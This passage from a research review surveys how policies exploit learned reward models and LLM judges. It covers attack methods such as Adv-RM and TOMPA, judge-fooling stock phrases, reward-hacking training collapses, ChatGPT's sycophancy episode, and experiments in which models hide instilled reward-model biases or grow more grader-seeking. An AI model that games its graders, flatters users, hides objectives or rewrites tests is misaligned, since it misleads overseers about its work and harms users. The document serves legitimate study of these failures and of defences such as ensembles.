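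The first term favours tokens that raise the score, and the second favours tokens that the bad policy is likely to write. If one token would bring the score to 1.0 and has a log-probability of −0.5, and another would bring it to 1.5 and has a log-probability of −2.0, then with α at 0.5 the totals are 0.75 and 0.5, and the method chooses the first. With α at 0.1, it chooses the second. The reward model was trained on complete responses, so its scores for unfinished ones are only a rough guide. The method also needs k queries per token, so a 100-token response takes 1,000 queries if k is 10.

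In tests on reward models trained on two safety datasets, the method found high-scoring bad responses about as well as random perturbation and attribute prompting did. It was better at finding low-scoring good responses, which those two methods mostly missed.

### Training a policy to attack

Steering leaves the policy's weights unchanged, so the search starts afresh for every prompt. Adv-RM, the method of Bukharin and colleagues at NVIDIA and Georgia Tech, instead uses reinforcement learning to train a policy that writes adversarial outputs for any prompt. To keep the responses bad, it uses a second reward model as a stand-in for the gold reward. Call the target R1 and the second model R2, both scaled to a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. The attacker's reward is

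R1(x, y) − λ · R2(x, y) if R1(x, y) > T(x)

R1(x, y) − C otherwise

T(x) is the average score the target gives ordinary responses to the prompt. C is a constant large enough to make any response below the threshold a poor choice for the attacker. The researchers tried values of 8, 10 and 12 for λ.

Four invented responses show what each part does. The table uses a threshold of 0, a λ of 10 and a C of 25.

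| Response | R1 | R2 | Attacker's reward | With λ = 1 | Without the threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good answer | 2 | 2 | −18 | 0 | −18 |
| Decent but overrated | 3 | 0 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Garbled, with a fair score | 0.5 | −2 | 20.5 | 2.5 | 20.5 |
| Bad on both models | −1 | −3 | −26 | −26 | 29 |

With the full reward, the garbled response gets the highest reward, which is what the method is meant to find. If the two models have equal weight, the decent but overrated answer gets the highest reward, although it isn't really bad. Without the threshold, the attacker writes responses that both models score badly.

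Experiments that removed parts of the method are consistent with this. Adv-RM met the strict criterion 93% of the time on the training prompts. The rate fell to 16% with equal weights and to zero without the threshold.

The last part is a filter that keeps a response only if the target scores it above the threshold and R1 − λR2 is more than 1.96 standard deviations above its average for ordinary responses. Without the filter, the rate was 73%. The filter uses only the two reward models, so the attacker can apply it without knowing the gold reward.

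The attacking policy started from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an open language model with 8 billion parameters. Training it took about 12 hours on 16 A100 graphics processors, about as long as ordinary policy training in the same project. The method needs no gradients from the target reward model, but it needs a second reward model that is often right where the target is wrong. The researchers acknowledge that Adv-RM will miss a bad response if both models overrate it.

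### How often Adv-RM succeeds

In the synthetic set-up, where the gold reward is a larger reward model, the results on test prompts were as follows.

| Method | Basic criterion | Strict criterion |
|---|---|---|
| Adv-RM | 100% | 100% |
| Overoptimised policy | 7.6% | 1.3% |
| TextFooler | 18.8% | 0% |
| StyleAdv | 0% | 0% |

For the second row, the researchers trained a policy on the target reward model's scores in the usual way, but for three times as many steps as gave the best results. They found many of its responses were still good, apart from quirks such as too much formatting. Optimising against it in this way rarely produced responses as bad as those Adv-RM finds.

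This test was favourable to Adv-RM. The target and the second reward model were both trained on the gold model's labels and differed only in the order of their training data. R2 was therefore an estimate of the quantity that decided whether an attack succeeded, and the attacker was pushing R2 down. Adv-RM also had four attempts at each prompt, and the researchers kept the one with the highest R1 − λR2, although the rewording attacks had many more attempts.

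When the attack targets real reward models, the second model has no such direct link to the judges. Bukharin and colleagues attacked three reward models that ranked near the top of RewardBench. People and two language models, DeepSeek-R1 and Llama 405B, judged the results by the basic criterion only. The last two columns show the human verdicts on the other methods.

| Target | Adv-RM, humans | Adv-RM, DeepSeek-R1 | Adv-RM, Llama 405B | Overoptimised policy, humans | TextFooler, humans |
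|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork, 27B | 100% | 99% | 99% | 20% | 20% |
| Llama-Nemotron, 70B | 83% | 71% | 24% | 24% | 13% |
| Nemotron, 340B | 79% | 76% | 82% | 18% | 18% |

Ordinary error would produce rates of around 20%, since careful people disagree on roughly a quarter of pairs. Rates of 79% and above are far outside that range. The annotators didn't know which method had produced each response, which makes the comparison fairer.

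The exact percentages are less certain, because the annotators saw only about 50 samples per method. The standard error on the 79% is nearly 6 points, so the true rate could easily be 70% or 90%. Even the perfect result against Skywork is somewhat uncertain, since an attack that works 94% of the time would succeed 50 times out of 50 in about one experiment in 20.

The judges disagreed most about the 70B target, where Llama 405B confirmed 24% of the attacks and humans 83%. With Llama 405B as the only judge, this reward model would have seemed by far the most robust of the three. The attacks may have fooled Llama 405B too, since it and the target both come from the Llama family and may share some errors. The scoring rule may also have lowered Llama 405B's figure. It counted a judge's preference only if the preference stayed the same when the two responses were swapped, so a judge that often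 favours the first response would confirm few attacks.

Model judges can also err in the other direction. DeepSeek-R1 judged 56% of TextFooler's attacks on Skywork successful, compared with 20% for human judges and 2% for Llama 405B.

### Different errors in different reward models

Adv-RM found a different weakness in each of the three targets. Skywork gave high scores to responses that repeated the prompt. The 70B model overrated long answers with nonsense in the middle, and the 340B model overrated answers without punctuation. A reader would quickly notice any of these flaws. Such responses also take little skill to write, so an attacker who knows about the weakness can exploit it without a trained policy.

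The attacks worked on prompts that the attacking policy hadn't seen in training, but mostly not on other reward models. The researchers report weak transfer for the attacks on Skywork and none between the two Nemotron models. This is partly because the attack on the 340B model used the 70B model as R2, so training rewarded the attacker for responses that the 70B model scored badly, and these were unlikely to fool it. The attack on the 70B model used a different, in-house model as R2, so its failure against the 340B model is better evidence that the two Nemotron models have different errors.

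An attacker who practises on a public reward model therefore can't count on the results working on other reward models. The experiment didn't test a surrogate fitted to the target's own answers, which might do better.

### Leaving natural language

An attacking policy that starts as a chatbot mostly writes readable text, even when that text is bad. It almost never produces long strings of unrelated tokens, so training is unlikely to find any that a reward model overrates.

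*Beyond Semantic Manipulation* (Zhang, Huo and colleagues, April 2026, later revised) presents the token mapping perturbation attack (TOMPA), which lets a policy explore gibberish while writing as it normally does. A language model represents each token as a number, its position in the vocabulary. TOMPA applies a fixed mapping to these numbers before the reward model scores the response, so the number for "dog" might stand for a fragment of computer code. The policy's fluent text therefore reaches the reward model as gibberish.

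The researchers used two mappings. One keeps the policy's token numbers but looks them up in the reward model's different vocabulary. The other shuffles the vocabulary randomly once and keeps that order throughout. The attacker receives only a score after each response, with no gradients and no second reward model. The policy learns which of its token sequences map to high-scoring strings.

The paper's first version fed the mapped tokens straight into the reward model, which a text-only service wouldn't allow. In the revised version, the reward model scores the mapped text. The attack still needs 800,000 scores (ten passes over 10,000 training prompts, with eight responses to each), about 200 times as many as it takes to solve for a linear head of width 4,096. A provider that monitors traffic would have a good chance of noticing.

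Zhang and colleagues attacked two 8-billion-parameter reward models from the Skywork-Reward-V2 series, one based on Llama 3.1 and one on Qwen3. They tested the attack on 100 new prompts with eight responses to each, and counted a success when a response scored higher than GPT-5's answer to the same prompt.

| Responses | Llama-based, mean score | Success | Qwen-based, mean score | Success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
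| GPT-5's answers | 17.5 | – | 8.1 | – |
| Random tokens | −3.4 | 0% | −7.9 | 1.0% |
| TOMPA, mismatched vocabulary | 33.6 | 97.6% | 16.9 | 97.9% |
| TOMPA, shuffled vocabulary | 43.8 | 100% | 14.8 | 92.9% |

The winning responses were repeated fragments of several languages mixed with code and, in some cases, tokens reserved for the model's internal use. No person or gold model judged them, but it's hard to imagine a judge preferring them to GPT-5's answers. With the mismatched vocabulary on the Llama-based model, their average lead was 16 points. Under the Bradley-Terry model, a lead of that size implies that a judge would choose GPT-5's answer about once in ten million comparisons.

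Most of the shuffled attack's failures on the Qwen-based model came from six prompts. All eight attempts failed on each of these prompts, accounting for 48 of the 57 unsuccessful responses.

### What the random tokens rule out

One possible explanation for these scores is that the reward model gives high scores to any text unlike its training data. If so, an attacker wouldn't need to search at all, and a developer could remove the problem by filtering out anything that doesn't look like language. The random-token control rules out this explanation. Random tokens averaged −3.4 on the Llama-based model, far below GPT-5's answers, and none of them succeeded. The reward model correctly gives low scores to most nonsense and very high scores to certain kinds of nonsense that training can find. (A filter for non-language might still stop the attack, but for a different reason.)

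A second, more closely matched comparison uses the same shuffled vocabulary before and after training. Before training, the policy's ordinary answers scored −18.2 on average when passed through this mapping, and 1.1% of them beat GPT-5. After training, the average was 43.8 and every response beat GPT-5. Because the mapping didn't change, the improvement came from the search.

Neither comparison shows which property of the strings produces the high scores. The trained responses are very repetitive, unlike the random tokens, so repetition might account for some of the difference. A control made of repeated random fragments would help test this.

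Zhang and colleagues tested the effect of length by shortening the successful responses for the mismatched vocabulary at intervals of 256 tokens and scoring each version. The shortest versions scored below zero. The average was about 7 at 1,792 tokens and more than 30 at the full 2,048. The researchers conclude that the patterns score highly only when the response is long enough. But the final 256 tokens may matter because of what they contain. The score comes from the vector at the last token, and the attacker received scores only for finished responses, so training may have placed the decisive tokens at the end. Attaching those 256 tokens to a shorter response would show whether length or content is responsible. A limit of 1,792 tokens would have prevented these particular responses, though the attacker could presumably train again under that limit.

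### Could a constrained policy reach these outputs?

The revised TOMPA experiments use no KL penalty, so the attacking policy can move any distance from its starting point. In normal training, the penalty for gibberish responses would far exceed the reward they gain. If the reference policy gives each token of a gibberish response an average probability of one in 100,000, a response of 2,048 tokens lies about 23,600 nats away. With a penalty coefficient β of 0.1, the penalty is about 2,360 points, while the attack's average gain over GPT-5's answers was only 7 to 26 points, depending on the target and the mapping. Repetition makes later tokens easier to predict, but even at an average probability of one in ten, the penalty would be about 470 points.

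Normal training also has no mapping between the policy and the reward model, so the policy would have to find the gibberish by chance. TOMPA therefore shows that someone with enough queries can find such outputs, which matters for a filter that scores text from strangers. It doesn't show that a policy held near its reference would ever write them.

Adv-RM's outputs are closer to what a policy might produce in training. An answer that lacks punctuation or repeats the prompt is unusual for a chatbot but not astronomically unlikely. However, most of the attacker's reward came from low scores on the second model, which pushed it toward such answers, and an ordinary policy isn't rewarded for those low scores.

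### What a benchmark rank says about robustness

A high benchmark rank did not protect models against either attack. The Llama-based model that TOMPA fooled in 97.6% to 100% of cases ranked first on RewardBench 2, and the Qwen-based one ranked sixth. These are too few models to show whether rank and robustness are related, especially as nobody ran the same attacks on low-ranked models for comparison.

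Benchmarks contain few responses like those an attacker looks for, so a reward model's errors on such responses barely change its score. Reward models may also be less reliable about bad things in general. Christian and colleagues compared reward models' rankings of people, things and concepts with those of website visitors. The Kendall correlation was 0.19 for the 100 items that people rated highest and only 0.08 for the 100 they rated lowest. This evidence is weak because the visitors weren't a representative sample.

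Bukharin and colleagues retrained a reward model on Adv-RM's outputs, which made it much harder to attack by the same method. The model's RewardBench score rose only from 83.3 to 84.0, so a buyer comparing the two versions by that score could hardly have told which was easier to attack. The success rate of a standard attack with a fixed number of queries would be more informative, provided that people check at least some of the results.

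## Does ordinary training find the same errors?

A policy in training can only exploit an error if it samples a response that triggers it. Suppose each training step samples 256 responses. A response that the policy writes once in 100 attempts appears two or three times per step, and if the reward model overrates it, the next updates make it more common. One that the policy writes once in a million attempts appears about once in 3,900 steps, which may be longer than the whole run. Training can still reach such a response gradually if each small change toward it raises the score, for example if answers grow longer a few words at a time.

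Deliberate attacks don't have this limit. In the Adv-RM tests, the attack met the strict criterion on 100% of prompts, while the overoptimised policy met it on only 1.3%. In other experiments, though, ordinary training found gross errors quickly, in one case within 100 steps.

### Two kinds of process reward model under attack

Tiwari and colleagues ran both deliberate attacks and ordinary training against the same process reward models, which score each step of a mathematical solution. The Skywork models, with 1.5 and 7 billion parameters, estimate after each step how likely the solution is to succeed, and the last estimate is the solution's score. The Qwen model, with 7 billion parameters, looks for the first wrong step, and the solution's score is that of its lowest-scoring step. If three steps score 0.9, 0.2 and 0.8, the solution scores 0.8 under the Skywork rule and 0.2 under the Qwen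 rule.

The researchers first used GPT-4o to make controlled changes to existing solutions or their questions. Rewording barely affected the scores. Four other types of change should have lowered them. The table gives the average change in score, on a scale from 0 to 1.

| Change | Qwen, 7B | Skywork, 7B |
|---|---|---|
| Different numbers in the question, same solution | −0.85 | −0.45 |
| Unfounded assumption added to the reasoning | −0.78 | −0.15 |
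| Unrelated question, same solution | −0.32 | −0.20 |
| Question removed | −0.07 | −0.20 |

The paper says that Skywork reliably penalises an unrelated question, typically by about 0.8, and that Qwen mostly misses it, but the averages in the third row show a larger penalty from Qwen. Whichever is right, at least one of the models often gives a good score to a solution of a different problem. The second row is harder to interpret. In the published example, the added assumption doesn't affect the rest of the calculation, so a small penalty might be reasonable.

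Next, the researchers used gradients to search for up to 100 tokens that would raise the scores of eight flawed solutions to problems from AIME 2024, an American mathematics competition for strong school students. They then tested the same tokens on eight flawed solutions from AIME 2025. With 100 tokens, the average score from the smaller Skywork model rose from 0.24 to 0.95 on the first set and from 0.31 to 0.92 on the second. The tokens were mostly mathematical connectives and formatting. The larger Skywork model's average rose only from 0.29 to 0.35 at best, and the Qwen model's average fell from 0.66 to 0.44.

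A search for higher scores has failed if it ends below its starting point, and a better search might have succeeded. Still, anyone who used this test to choose a reward model would have picked Qwen.

### Training a policy on the same models

In the last stage, Tiwari and colleagues trained a policy with 1.5 billion parameters on the AIME 2024 problems. They used GRPO, a form of reinforcement learning that samples several responses to each prompt and makes those scoring above the group's average more likely. The process reward model supplied the only reward, and the researchers tracked how many answers were correct.

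| Reward model | Score | True accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Skywork, 1.5B | Rose from about 0.1 to above 0.8 | Near zero, with a peak of 3–4% |
| Qwen, 7B | Reached 1.0 within 100 steps | Fell to 0% |

AIME 2024 has 30 problems, so an accuracy of 3–4% means about one correct answer.

The Qwen model, which had withstood the token search, failed completely here. The policy ended up answering every problem with the same stock sentence, which introduces a solution without starting it. This answer contains no wrong step, so the worst-step rule gives it full marks. The token search couldn't find it because it had to keep the flawed solution, whose wrong step held the score down, while the policy could leave the solution out. A failed attack therefore doesn't put an upper limit on what training can exploit, because training may be able to change things the attack can't.

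The stock sentence is also close to what a chatbot normally writes. Suppose the reference policy opens one answer in 1,000 with it, and one in 10,000 of those answers stops there. A policy that always writes the sentence and stops is then about 16 nats from the reference, compared with roughly 23,600 for TOMPA's gibberish. If β is 0.1, the penalty is 1.6, which is more than the highest possible score. If β is 0.01, the penalty is 0.16, and collapsing to the stock sentence probably still increases the reward after the penalty.

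When trained with the Skywork model, the policy learned to write elaborate but flawed solutions. To measure the effect of style on the score, the researchers reworded its solutions to AIME 2025 problems without changing the mathematics. The untrained policy's solutions scored 0.25 on average, the trained policy's 0.64, and the reworded ones 0.47. Wording therefore accounted for 0.17 of the 0.40 gain, or 43%. In the earlier test, rewording had lowered the scores of ordinary solutions by only about 0.02 on the larger Skywork model, so training had probably moved the policy towards phrasing that the reward model scores too highly. Accuracy hardly rose, so the other 57% isn't evidence of better mathematics. It may come from other features that survive rewording, such as the amount of apparent working.

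The choice of policy and problems made this outcome likely. A policy that solves only about one problem in 30 can gain little reward except by exploiting the reward model's errors. A stronger policy would write both correct and incorrect solutions to the same problem, and training it with a reward model that usually scores the correct ones higher would raise its accuracy, at least at first. Training on only 30 prompts also puts little pressure on a policy to learn anything general. The experiment shows that ordinary training can find gross errors quickly when the policy can rarely solve the problems. It can't show how often this happens when the difficulty of the problems suits the policy, although developers do have reason to train on problems at the edge of a model's ability.

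### Model judges that accept empty answers

Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge*, describe a similar collapse that they noticed while training a policy on questions with known answers. A model judge, Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, received the question, the reference answer and the policy's response, and judged whether the response matched the reference. The reward was 1 for a match and 0 otherwise. In one run, responses shrank to fewer than 30 tokens while the KL divergence rose sharply. The policy had stopped solving problems and wrote only generic opening phrases, which the judge kept accepting.

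The researchers then tested a range of judges with ten empty responses. Some were just punctuation or a blank space, and others were stock phrases of the kind that introduce a solution. They submitted each response as the answer to every question in five test sets, ranging from school arithmetic to competition mathematics and general reasoning. None of the responses answers a question, so every acceptance is an error. In the table, the worst case is the highest error rate for any one response on any one test set. The last column gives each judge's agreement with people on ordinary answers, measured by Cohen's kappa, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect.

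| Judge | Average error rate | Worst case | Agreement with people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3, 70B | 80.6% | 95.1% | 0.81 |
| Llama 3, 8B | 76.9% | 92.0% | 0.73 |
| Qwen2.5, 72B | 66.8% | 90.9% | 0.88 |
| GPT-4o | 14.6% | 53.6% | 0.90 |
| Omni-Judge | 14.3% | 54.1% | 0.81 |
| Qwen2.5, 7B | 12.6% | 31.0% | 0.80 |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 12.4% | 57.7% | – |
| General-Verifier | 9.7% | 87.0% | 0.70 |
| OpenAI o1 | 6.0% | 37.3% | – |
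| Multi-sub RM | 1.1% | 11.5% | 0.91 |
| Repaired judge, 32B | 0.8% | 5.4% | 0.87 |
| Repaired judge, 7B | 0.1% | 2.9% | 0.90 |

A judge's agreement with people on ordinary answers was a poor predictor of these errors. Qwen2.5-72B agreed with people almost as well as GPT-4o did but accepted two thirds of the empty responses. The general-purpose judges had been told to answer no if a solution was unclear or incomplete, so the instructions weren't the cause. All these models date from 2025 or earlier, and newer judges may do better.

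Larger judges weren't safer. In the Qwen2.5 series, models with 7 to 14 billion parameters had low error rates and good agreement, but the error rate rose again at 32 and 72 billion. The smallest model accepted the fewest empty responses, but its kappa of 0.10 made it useless as a judge. Asking the judge to reason first and taking the majority of five verdicts lowered the 72B model's average error rate from 66.8% to 50.9% but raised the 7B model's from 12.6% to 40.4%.

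In mathematics, hiding the question from the judge cut the 72B model's error rate from 87.6% to zero on school arithmetic and from 78.7% to 2.8% on a harder set. One possible explanation is that the judge, when it can see the question, works out the answer itself and compares that with the reference answer, ignoring the response. But this can't explain all the errors, because the rate on a set of general reasoning questions only fell from 62.3% to 50.1%. Zhao and colleagues also caution that a judge often needs the question to assess answers outside mathematics.

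To address the problem, they trained a judge on examples of it. They started with 160,000 labelled responses that other researchers had used to train a judge called Multi-sub RM. For 20,000 of the questions, they had GPT-4o-mini write a new solution, kept only its first sentence and labelled that sentence as wrong. They trained Qwen2.5 models with 7 and 32 billion parameters on all 180,000 examples. The added data contained none of the ten test responses.

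The repair sacrificed little accuracy. On VerifyBench, a test of judges that compare responses with reference answers, the repaired 7B judge was right 94.5% of the time and Multi-sub RM 95.0%. On a harder version, the repaired judge did better, scoring 84.4% to Multi-sub RM's 82.5%. Most of the gain in robustness came from the original data. Both judges started from Qwen2.5-7B, which had an average error rate of 12.6%. Training on the 160,000 ordinary examples cut the rate to 1.1%, and the additions cut it further to 0.1%.

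These error rates come from a fixed list of responses that resemble the added examples. A policy trained on the repaired judge might find others. The researchers suggest looking at phrases from later in a solution, such as remarks about checking or reconsidering the work.

In both collapses, the policy only had to learn to stop early. A policy that writes full solutions already writes an opening to most of them, so it doesn't have to discover any unusual text. Ordinary training can therefore find empty openings much more easily than the unpunctuated answers or repeated prompts that Adv-RM found.

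### Flattery and goblins in ChatGPT

The clearest cases of training on a flawed reward in commercial systems come from the developers' own accounts. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes an update to GPT-4o, released in ChatGPT on 24 and 25 April 2025. The updated model flattered users, endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI began to withdraw the update on 28 April.

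The update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and changed how the model used memory and recent data. In its early assessment, OpenAI said that each change had looked beneficial alone, but that together they weakened the primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. OpenAI added that user feedback can favour agreeable answers and probably amplified the shift towards sycophancy.

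A small change in weights can have this effect. Suppose the primary reward scores a candid answer 1 point higher than a flattering one, and the user-feedback reward scores the flattering answer 2 points higher. If the feedback reward has a weight of 0.3, the candid answer scores 0.4 higher overall. If the weight is 0.6, the flattering answer scores 0.2 higher, and training starts to push the policy toward flattery.

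This differs from the errors that adversarial outputs exploit. The feedback reward may have predicted users' ratings quite accurately, in which case the fault lay in treating a rating as a measure of what is good for the user. A more robust predictor of thumbs-ups would have had the same fault. OpenAI doesn't explain how it turned ratings into a reward or compare the update with and without that reward, so it's unclear how much the reward contributed to the problem. According to the commentary *GPT-4o sycophancy post mortem*, Ryan Lowe, formerly of OpenAI, nonetheless considered it risky to include thumbs-up data at all.

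The case is better evidence about detection. Results from OpenAI's offline tests and a small user trial looked good. Some expert testers felt the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy and released the update. OpenAI normally uses thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, among other measures, in its user trials. To that extent, the trial used the same imperfect signal as the training, so it was unlikely to reveal the problem.

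In the second case, OpenAI traced a habit to a particular reward. Starting with GPT-5.1, its models increasingly mentioned goblins, gremlins and other creatures in their metaphors. According to OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026), ChatGPT's optional "Nerdy" personality produced 2.5% of all responses but 66.7% of the mentions of goblins. That is about 78 times as many mentions per response as in other responses.

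OpenAI compared responses containing the words "goblin" or "gremlin" with responses to the same training tasks that didn't contain them. The reward for the Nerdy personality gave higher scores to responses with these words in 76.2% of the datasets OpenAI examined. This reward applied only when the Nerdy setting was on, but use of the words rose by nearly the same proportion when the setting was off as when it was on. OpenAI attributes this to the habit spreading from one setting to the other, and notes that later training on the model's own responses can reinforce such a habit.

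The post shows ordinary training finding and amplifying a small, unintended preference in a reward. It doesn't specify what kind of grader produced the reward, though playfulness is hard to score without a language model. A single answer that mentions a goblin wouldn't meet the strict criterion for an adversarial output, since the rest of the answer may be good. The preference mattered because training applied it repeatedly. Tracing it took months. OpenAI first saw the pattern clearly in November 2025 and retired the personality in March 2026. By then, it had already begun to train GPT-5.5 with the habit.

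### Policies that know about their graders

In the cases so far, the policy has had to find the grader's errors by trial and error. A language model could also learn about graders from text and act on what it has learned. The rarity of a response would then offer less protection, because the policy could try it as soon as it had reason to think a grader would score it highly.

Marks and colleagues tested a version of this in 2025, in an experiment on whether auditors can discover a model's hidden objective. According to *Diff Mining* (2026), which reuses their model, they trained it to hold 52 false beliefs about what reward models prefer. One was that reward models rate recipes higher if they include chocolate, even where chocolate doesn't belong. Further training taught the model to hide these biases. Marks and colleagues reported that the model also exploited supposed biases that training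 had never rewarded it for exploiting, so it had learned something more general than a set of specific habits.

This shows that a policy can come to pursue whatever it believes graders reward, but the researchers set out to create such a policy. Its beliefs were also false, so adding chocolate to a recipe would not raise its score from a real reward model unless that model happened to share the bias.

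Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, looked for the same tendency in models from ordinary training. They trained two copies of a model on invented documents. The first copy's documents implied that graders reward a certain coding style and that OpenAI's leadership prefers the opposite, and the second copy's documents reversed the two preferences. They then measured how much more often the first copy used the style than the second. If the first uses it in 70% of programs and the second in 30%, the gap is 40 percentage points in the graders' favour. If the model used the style merely because it had read a lot about it, both copies would use it equally often and there would be no gap.

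The researchers applied this to successive checkpoints from a reinforcement-learning run of OpenAI's o3 model that included no safety training. The gap in favour of graders tended to grow as training went on, while gaps between pairs of other authorities, such as users and OpenAI's leadership, stayed comparatively flat and close to zero. In two honesty tests, what graders supposedly preferred also affected the late checkpoint's behaviour much more than the early checkpoint's. In one test, the model could complete its task only by breaking an explicit promise.

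As a check, they applied the method to a version of gpt-oss-120b that other researchers had trained to exploit flaws in its rewards. The average gap was 86 points, compared with 33 for the unmodified model. A similarly trained version of Kimi K2.5 changed much less.

These results show that reinforcement learning can make a model more responsive to what it believes about graders, but not that the model had found any real error in a learned reward model. Højmark and colleagues use "grader" broadly, and the documents in their coding experiments described graders for tasks with checkable answers.

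The survey by Wang and colleagues distinguishes exploiting a learned reward model or judge from tampering with the environment, for example by rewriting the tests that check a program or altering the logs. A policy that rewrites its tests gets full marks without needing a high score from any learned model. Such cases are evidence about how policies behave and how secure test environments are, but not about how often training finds a reward model's errors.

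The same caution applies to two Anthropic system cards, the documents that accompany new models. As Højmark and colleagues summarise them, the card for Claude Opus 4.8 reports that a monitor of the model's internal activity detected awareness of a grader in about 5% of sampled training episodes. The card for Claude Fable 5 reports that the model increasingly tracks whether its environment can be exploited for reward, and that this can affect its behaviour. Højmark and colleagues point out that these findings concern awareness of graders and don't measure reward-seeking directly. They are even less direct evidence that a policy exploited a learned reward model.

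### Does the weakness matter in practice?

Gleave and colleagues at FAR.AI, an AI safety research group, argue in *AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* (2023) that machine-learning systems' persistent vulnerability to adversarial attacks undermines training on learned rewards. They know of no system for a non-trivial task that has withstood a well-resourced attack. Their main example is KataGo, a superhuman Go program, which lost 97% of games to an opponent trained with less than 14% as much computing. Reward models will probably be vulnerable too, and training gives the policy a direct incentive to exploit them, because it rewards high scores however the policy gets them. Gleave and colleagues therefore rate the risk of exploitation as high for training on learned rewards, and as low to medium for imitation learning, which doesn't reward a policy for fooling anything.

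They give a subjective probability of 20% that researchers will solve adversarial robustness before transformative AI arrives, 45% that researchers will solve it afterwards, and 35% that no one ever will.

Critics reply that the reward model only has to give good feedback on the responses the policy writes during training. It doesn't have to withstand every attack, because the developer releases the policy and can discard the reward model. When the policy starts to exploit an error, people can label the new responses, and the developer can update the reward model before continuing. Critics also point out that InstructGPT, which was trained with a learned reward model, followed instructions better than GPT-3 and wrote less toxic text, and that developers have relied on the method ever since. In their view, a policy that exploits its reward model mostly produces obvious rubbish, which developers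 have strong commercial reasons to fix.

The KataGo result and the attacks in the previous section support the first step of Gleave and colleagues' argument, that the errors exist and a determined search can find them. They don't support the second step, that ordinary training will find them, because in each case somebody built an attacker to find them. Gleave and colleagues acknowledge that the adversary in training may be a fairly crude optimiser. The low success rate of the overoptimised policy in the Adv-RM tests supports the critics, as do the many cases in which people preferred a policy after it was trained on a reward model. The scaling experiments partly support both sides, since gold reward usually rose for a while before it fell.

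The training collapses with process reward models and model judges are the best evidence that ordinary training can find severe errors without an attacker. But they also fit the critics' view that such failures are impossible to miss. Accuracy fell to zero in one and answers shrank to a line in the other, so a developer who read ten responses would have stopped either run.

The two ChatGPT cases fit that picture less well, because the answers were fluent and many users liked them. OpenAI withdrew the sycophantic update within days, but only after releasing it, and the goblins persisted through several models. Both cases suggest that exploitation isn't always obvious, although neither clearly involved the kind of adversarial weakness that worries Gleave and colleagues.

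Much then depends on whether human feedback can keep up with the policy. A run of 10,000 steps with 256 responses per step produces about 2.6 million responses, or about 78 for each prompt on which InstructGPT's labelers compared answers. People can check only a small sample. That sample may be enough if training mostly brings out abilities the model already has, since this takes relatively few steps. Gleave and colleagues worry that the policy will exploit an error faster than people can correct it, or will learn to trick people as well as the reward model. The danger is greater if training must teach skills beyond those of the labelers, because that takes many more steps and the labelers are less able to judge the results.

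Opinions also differ on whether briefly exploiting an error in the reward model has lasting effects on a policy once the error is corrected. Optimists think the policy has only wasted some training, while pessimists think correction may teach it to exploit errors that people are less likely to notice. The experiment by Højmark and colleagues gives the pessimistic view some support, because late checkpoints responded more to what they believed graders wanted. However, the experiment didn't track a policy while it exploited an error and was then corrected.

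A developer could avoid the question by discarding any policy that had exploited an error. After each stage of training, people would judge the new policy's responses. If they found errors, the developer would correct the reward model, return the policy to its previous checkpoint and repeat the stage. Each repeated stage would require at least twice as much training, and the method would still miss any error the judges didn't notice.

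## Do ensembles of reward models prevent exploitation?

Adv-RM found a different weakness in each of three reward models, and its attacks on one mostly failed on the others. This suggests that developers could defend against such attacks by scoring each response with several reward models, called an ensemble, and combining the scores. A response that exploits one member's error should then lose to better responses, because the other members score it correctly. How well this works depends on how the developer combines the scores and how often the members make the same mistake.

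### Three ways to combine scores

The simplest combined score is the mean of the members' scores. A more cautious choice is the minimum, also known as worst-case optimisation, which gives a response the lowest score it received from any member. The third rule starts from the mean and subtracts a penalty for disagreement:

combined score = mean − λ · variance

The variance is the average squared distance of the members' scores from their mean, and λ sets the size of the penalty.

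Suppose an ensemble of three reward models scores three responses to the same prompt. A is a decent answer, B is a bad answer that one model greatly overrates, and C is a bad answer that all three overrate.

| Response | Members' scores | Mean | Minimum | Mean − 0.5 · variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2.0, 2.1, 1.9 | 2.00 | 1.9 | 2.00 |
| B | 5.0, 1.0, 0.9 | 2.30 | 0.9 | 0.48 |
| C | 5.0, 5.1, 4.9 | 5.00 | 4.9 | 5.00 |

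A ranks below B under the mean but above it under the minimum and the variance penalty. Any λ above about 0.08 reverses the mean's ranking of the two. But C ranks first under all three rules because its scores look exactly like those of an excellent answer.

The right λ depends on the scale of the scores. Doubling every score doubles the mean but quadruples the variance, so λ must be halved to have the same effect. Subtracting a multiple of the standard deviation instead avoids this problem.

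Both cautious rules also work only if the members share a zero point, which Bradley-Terry training doesn't provide. If the first member scored every response to this prompt 6 points lower, its own ranking and the ranking by the mean would stay the same. But the minimum would now be −4.0 for A and −1.0 for B, so the minimum would select B, as would the variance penalty. Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, prevent this by adding a small penalty to the training loss that keeps the two scores in each pair centred near zero.

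### Members that differ only in their random seed

Of the ways to get several full reward models, training the same one repeatedly with different random seeds takes the fewest resources. Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023) tested this in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, using the gold-model design of Gao, Schulman and Hilton. Their gold reward model had 7 billion parameters, the policy had 1.4 billion, and each of the main ensemble's five members had only 44 million. The members learned from the same comparisons and differed only in the starting weights of the reward head and the order of the data. In one version, the researchers reversed 25% of the labels to imitate disagreement between human labelers.

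With best-of-n, the minimum and the variance penalty showed no overoptimisation up to n = 12,500, with or without the reversed labels. The mean did equally well on clean labels but overoptimised on noisy ones. All three rules ended with a higher gold reward than the average single reward model, by up to about 30% with clean labels and 75% with noisy ones.

Overoptimisation was harder to prevent in reinforcement learning. Without a KL penalty, the minimum and the variance penalty reduced it but didn't eliminate it. Adding a KL penalty with a coefficient of 0.01 prevented it without noticeably lowering the gold reward. A single reward model needed a coefficient of 0.2, which lowered the final gold reward considerably.

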